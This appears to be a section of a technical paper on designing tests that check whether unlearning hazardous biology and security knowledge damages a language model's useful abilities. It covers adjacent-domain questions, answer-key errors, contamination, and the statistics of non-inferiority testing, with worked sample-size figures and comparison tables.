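A developer who doesn't say who will use the model, and for what, has no basis for choosing the questions or the margin. In biology the users might be nursing students learning how a vaccine works, technicians running diagnostic tests and statisticians analysing vaccine trials. In security they might be administrators reading logs or deciding which software to patch first. A 5-point loss may not matter to a student who checks the answer in a textbook, but it could matter a lot to an administrator.

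Naming the tasks also helps keep evaluators from choosing test questions because they are easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and that 38.2% reused data from human exams or other existing sources. Virology exam questions are easy to find, but researchers outside the companies that run the models can't easily get the requests that nurses actually type. Developers could get both the tasks and their proportions by sampling their own request logs.

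### Adjacent domains at several distances

A valid measure should include questions ranging from the edge of the hazardous topic to subjects with no connection to it. A test that covers only fields far from the hazard misses the damage, and one limited to the nearest field can't show where the damage stops. Much of what the second test records may also be loss the developer intended.

RippleBench comes closest to this, and its procedure is more useful than the finished dataset. Rinberg and colleagues designed the procedure so that other texts can replace Wikipedia and another distance measure can replace the search ranking. A version built on security manuals would fill the largest gap, since RippleBench has only been used to test biological unlearning. The paper also plots its main curves against cosine similarity, which directly measures how alike two texts' embeddings are and is a better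 scale than rank for comparing topics.

In addition to accounting for distance in subject matter, a retain test needs questions that resemble the forget data only in wording, such as the bath-bomb probe and SUITE's question about Challenger Deep.

### Answers that experts have checked

Errors in the answer key do more harm in a test of preserved usefulness than in most tests, because they hide losses. On Gema and colleagues' sample of virology questions, a total loss would appear only about two-fifths as large when scored with the published key. At that ratio, a measured fall of 5 points could correspond to a real loss of about 12. A developer who promised to stay within 5 points would then appear to have kept the promise despite exceeding the limit.

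The same applies to any fault that makes a test less sensitive, such as ambiguous questions or questions so hard that the base model was already guessing. These faults mostly add noise when a test is used to compare models, but they help a developer who is trying to show that nothing was lost.

Checking takes work but is feasible, since Gema and colleagues' experts managed about 400 questions each. Nobody has done the same for RippleBench.

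### Written answers as well as multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and need no judge, so they are worth keeping. On their own, however, they can pass a model that picks the right answer but can't write a sentence about it. Ko and colleagues make this objection to Li and colleagues' tests, and their RMU results support it. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the problem goes beyond unlearning, since benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

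Written answers are hard to mark reliably. In a small side study, Singh changed only the rule that picks out the final answer from a model's reply, and measured accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same replies. That is one model on one task, but the change is larger than unlearning usually causes in a general benchmark. Experts should therefore grade a sample of the replies from both models, so that the developer knows how often the automatic judge is wrong and whether it favours one of them.

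Written answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, when questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. For multiple choice, Miller recommends recording the probability that the model gives to the right letter instead of a mark of 0 or 1. This would suit unlearning well, because a model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 40% has clearly lost something but may still earn the mark.

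### Prompts that mention the hazardous field

Without such prompts, a test will pass a model that answers a question about chlorophyll and produces gibberish when a note about biosecurity comes first. Ling and colleagues set out the possible combinations in a way that other evaluators could copy:

| Question | Surrounding text | What the unlearned model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary | Answer |
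| Harmless | From the hazardous field | Answer |
| Hazardous | Harmless | Fail |
| Hazardous | None | Fail |

Most studies test only the first and last rows. The third row checks for the opposite error, in which a harmless introduction brings the hazardous knowledge back. The base model has to answer the same prompts, and a separate version of the prompts is needed for security.

### Results by domain

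Even if an evaluation meets all the requirements so far, averaging scores across fields, as in the overall MMLU score, can hide a loss in one of them. Each field therefore needs its own score and its own margin.

Publishing the answers to individual questions would help even more, since readers could regroup them. A gene therapist who disagrees with the developer about viral vectors could drop or add questions on that topic and recompute the loss. Singh found that none of the 16 compression claims came with such answers for the tasks it relied on.

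### Questions that played no part in training or selection

If a model trains on a test's questions, its score on that test no longer measures what it kept after unlearning. This happened with TruthfulQA when Ko and colleagues used all 817 of its questions as retain data for three methods, following an established practice for LLMU. They reported the TruthfulQA score alongside the general benchmarks. ARC-easy, a school science test, was not in the retain data.

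| Method | Retain data | TruthfulQA | ARC-easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | TruthfulQA | 56.0 → 60.7 | 79.9 → 69.2 |
| GAKL | TruthfulQA | 56.0 → 58.1 | 79.9 → 72.5 |
| NPOGD | TruthfulQA | 56.0 → 57.5 | 79.9 → 77.0 |
| RMU | Wikitext | 55.3 → 55.3 | 81.3 → 81.2 |

With all three methods, the score rose on the questions the model had trained on and fell on the others. LLMU had the largest rise and the largest fall, so a reader who saw only TruthfulQA would rank first the model that ARC-easy shows to be the most damaged of the three. Ko and colleagues attribute the rise to the retain data. RMU's score on TruthfulQA didn't change, but it is a weaker comparison because it started from a different base model and had a different task.

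Choosing the final model by its test score is a milder form of the same error. Suppose a developer tries 36 settings, as Li and colleagues did for LLMU, and all 36 are equally good. On a 166-question test where a fifth of the answers change, chance moves each score by about 3.5 points either way. If those chance errors were independent, the best of the 36 would look about 7 points better than it is. Models trained with different settings of one method probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure is smaller.

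Measured usefulness also depends on when unlearning stops. After Ko and colleagues ran LLMU for 600 steps, the model still gave harmful replies to 2 of the 50 forget examples, and its answers to adjacent questions averaged 7.0 out of 10. By step 740 it gave no harmful replies to those examples, but the average had fallen to 3.4. Developers should see such figures before choosing a stopping point. The questions used to make that choice become part of the tuning set, so the published score has to come from a second, unused set.

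Choosing questions by how the models answer them also distorts the result. Ko and colleagues recommend tests that adapt to each unlearned model, but such tests have the same selection problem as the 98.7% figure. Keeping only questions that the base model got right distorts the result less obviously. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, so the same unaltered model would appear to show a loss if tested again.

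### "No significant drop" is not evidence of no loss

If a question set is small enough, almost any loss from unlearning will be statistically insignificant. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score by 5 points on a set of 100 computer security questions, and 20% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the measured loss is 4.4 points, so the measured loss must reach 8.7 points to be significant on a standard test. About four in five such evaluations would find no significant drop.

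The calculation behind this is short. Ask both models the same $n$ questions and record the difference on each: 1 if only the base model was right, −1 if only the unlearned model was right, and 0 if they scored the same. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the scores differ and $d$ the average difference, which is the net loss. The squared difference is 1 on a share $p$ of the questions and 0 on the rest, so its average is $p$ and the variance is $p - d^2$. Miller's formula for paired scores then gives

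$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p-d^2}{n}}$$

An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a two-sided test at the 5% level needs $d$ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p-d^2}{d^2}$$

With $p = 0.20$ and $d = 0.05$, the required sample is 7.85 × 79, or about 620 questions. The model would newly fail about 78 of them and newly pass about 47. Detecting a 2-point loss with the same $p$ takes about 3,900 questions.

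Detecting a loss is still a different task from showing that there isn't one. For that, the evaluator turns the test round and starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin $m$. The model passes only if the data rule this out, which at the 5% level means that

$$d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also requires that the model hasn't improved by more than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, and *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that non-inferiority testing is the same procedure with one of the two limits removed. The one-sided version is the right one here because it isn't a problem if unlearning makes a model better at nursing questions.

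If the true loss is zero, a model has an 80% chance of passing when

$$n \approx 6.18\,\frac{p}{m^2}$$

| Answers that change | Loss or margin | Questions needed to detect a loss of that size | Questions needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 310 | 250 |
| 20% | 5 points | 620 | 490 |
| 30% | 5 points | 930 | 740 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,920 | 3,090 |

Singh gives the second formula for the two-sided equivalence test, but it suits the one-sided claim better. With the number of questions it calls for, an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each half of the equivalence test but only about a 60% chance of passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% takes about 1.4 times as many questions.

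The figures in the last column are also minimums, because they assume that unlearning caused no loss. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, the evaluator has to resolve the remaining 3 points, which raises the number of questions needed from 490 to about 1,370. A developer with a slightly damaged model therefore needs either a much longer test or a wider margin.

The 20% is a plausible guess for mild damage. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and on MMLU the median share of changed answers was 14%, with a quarter of the comparisons above 26%. The share must be higher where unlearning does serious harm, because it can't be smaller than the net loss in accuracy. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's virology score by 26.5 points, so at least 26.5% of its virology answers changed.

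Other fields publish tests of this kind. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets a margin of 3 percentage points, or about 16 of its 542 programming tasks. A common form of 4-bit compression passed clearly for the 3-billion-parameter model. It narrowly missed the 5% significance level for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models after a correction for testing several sizes. Even 542 tasks may therefore be too few for a 3-point margin.

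A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) reports significant gaps between English and Korean puzzle-solving for four models on 900 matched puzzles. None exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models tested performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 points. That margin suited the puzzles, but a technician might well object to losing 10 points on questions about diagnostic tests.

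The formulas assume that questions are independent, so a test needs more questions than they give when a test-writer draws several from one textbook chapter. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller finds a standard error three times what the simple formula gives. The test is therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Covering more fields also requires more questions per field. If a developer claims that all of eight fields stayed within the margin, each must pass. With 490 questions per field and no real loss anywhere, each field has an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that all eight pass is only about 17% (0.8⁸). Raising it to 80% takes about 1,000 questions per field and 8,000 in all, which is more than Gema and colleagues' experts reviewed. Most developers would have to name fewer fields or accept wider margins.

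None of this makes up for a badly chosen test. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by 1.0 point. If 14% of the answers changed, the standard error is 0.3 points and the upper limit on the loss is about 1.5 points. The model would therefore pass a properly declared and paired non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, even though it scores at about chance on virology.

### Specialist benchmarks and their double use

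Specialist tests already exist for some of the adjacent fields, and two in biology are obvious candidates. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions about everyday biology research tasks, such as reading figures, using the literature and handling DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Both are closer to professional work than MMLU's textbook questions.

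Developers and safety researchers also use tests like the Virology Capabilities Test to measure hazard. A model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment can help a vaccine laboratory or someone trying to cause harm with a virus. If an unlearned model's score on the test collapses, a hazard evaluator will count that as success even though virologists have lost useful help. Li and colleagues include expert-level virology in the knowledge that unlearning should remove, so by their definition most of the test measures hazardous knowledge, as WMDP does.

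LAB-Bench is easier to use as a retain test, because it covers skills that any biology laboratory needs, such as reading figures and planning routine DNA procedures. But a developer would still have to sort the questions one by one before unlearning, and some would be hard to classify. For example, a question about growing cells matters to both cancer researchers and virologists.

The developer's plans for access can settle part of the dispute. If vetted specialists will use the base model, the public model doesn't have to keep expert virology, and the Virology Capabilities Test can serve only as a hazard test. The public model's retain test would then concentrate on what students, nurses and patients ask. If there is no such access, vaccine researchers have only the unlearned model, and the expert questions they need belong in the retain test, even if that complicates the hazard score. In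 either case, the same question shouldn't count toward both the forgetting score and the usefulness score.

Expert tests also have a practical limit, because a small model such as Zephyr-7B would probably score near the guessing rate on them even before unlearning, leaving its score little room to fall. They are better suited to the strongest current models, which hardly any of the unlearning studies have used.

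### How the existing tests compare

In the table, "partly" covers several shortfalls. MT-Bench has realistic chat tasks but no named users, and RippleBench reports results by distance but does not separate them by field. The context tests use MMLU's answer keys, and Ling and colleagues had models write out answers to only some of the questions.

The table shows whether an evaluator can produce new questions once a developer has used the old ones, because keeping a test out of training and tuning is up to the developer. The last row gives the smallest loss that each test has an 80% chance of ruling out if there was no loss, assuming that 20% of answers change. The range for RippleBench depends on how strongly results on questions from the same article are correlated. The figure for the knowledge-hole probes is based on scoring each of the 105 written answers as either acceptable or not.

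| Requirement | Overall MMLU | Single MMLU subjects | MT-Bench | RippleBench | Knowledge-hole probes | Context tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named users and tasks | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Adjacent domains at several distances | No | Partly | No | Yes, biology only | Partly | No |
| Answers checked by experts | Partly | Partly, poor in virology | No | No | No | Partly |
| Written answers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
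| Harmless questions in hazardous context | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, biology only |
| Results by domain | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| New questions after contamination | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Smallest loss it can rule out | 1 point | 9 to 11 points | Not an accuracy score | 2 to 5 points at each distance | 11 points | 14 points for the paired cues |
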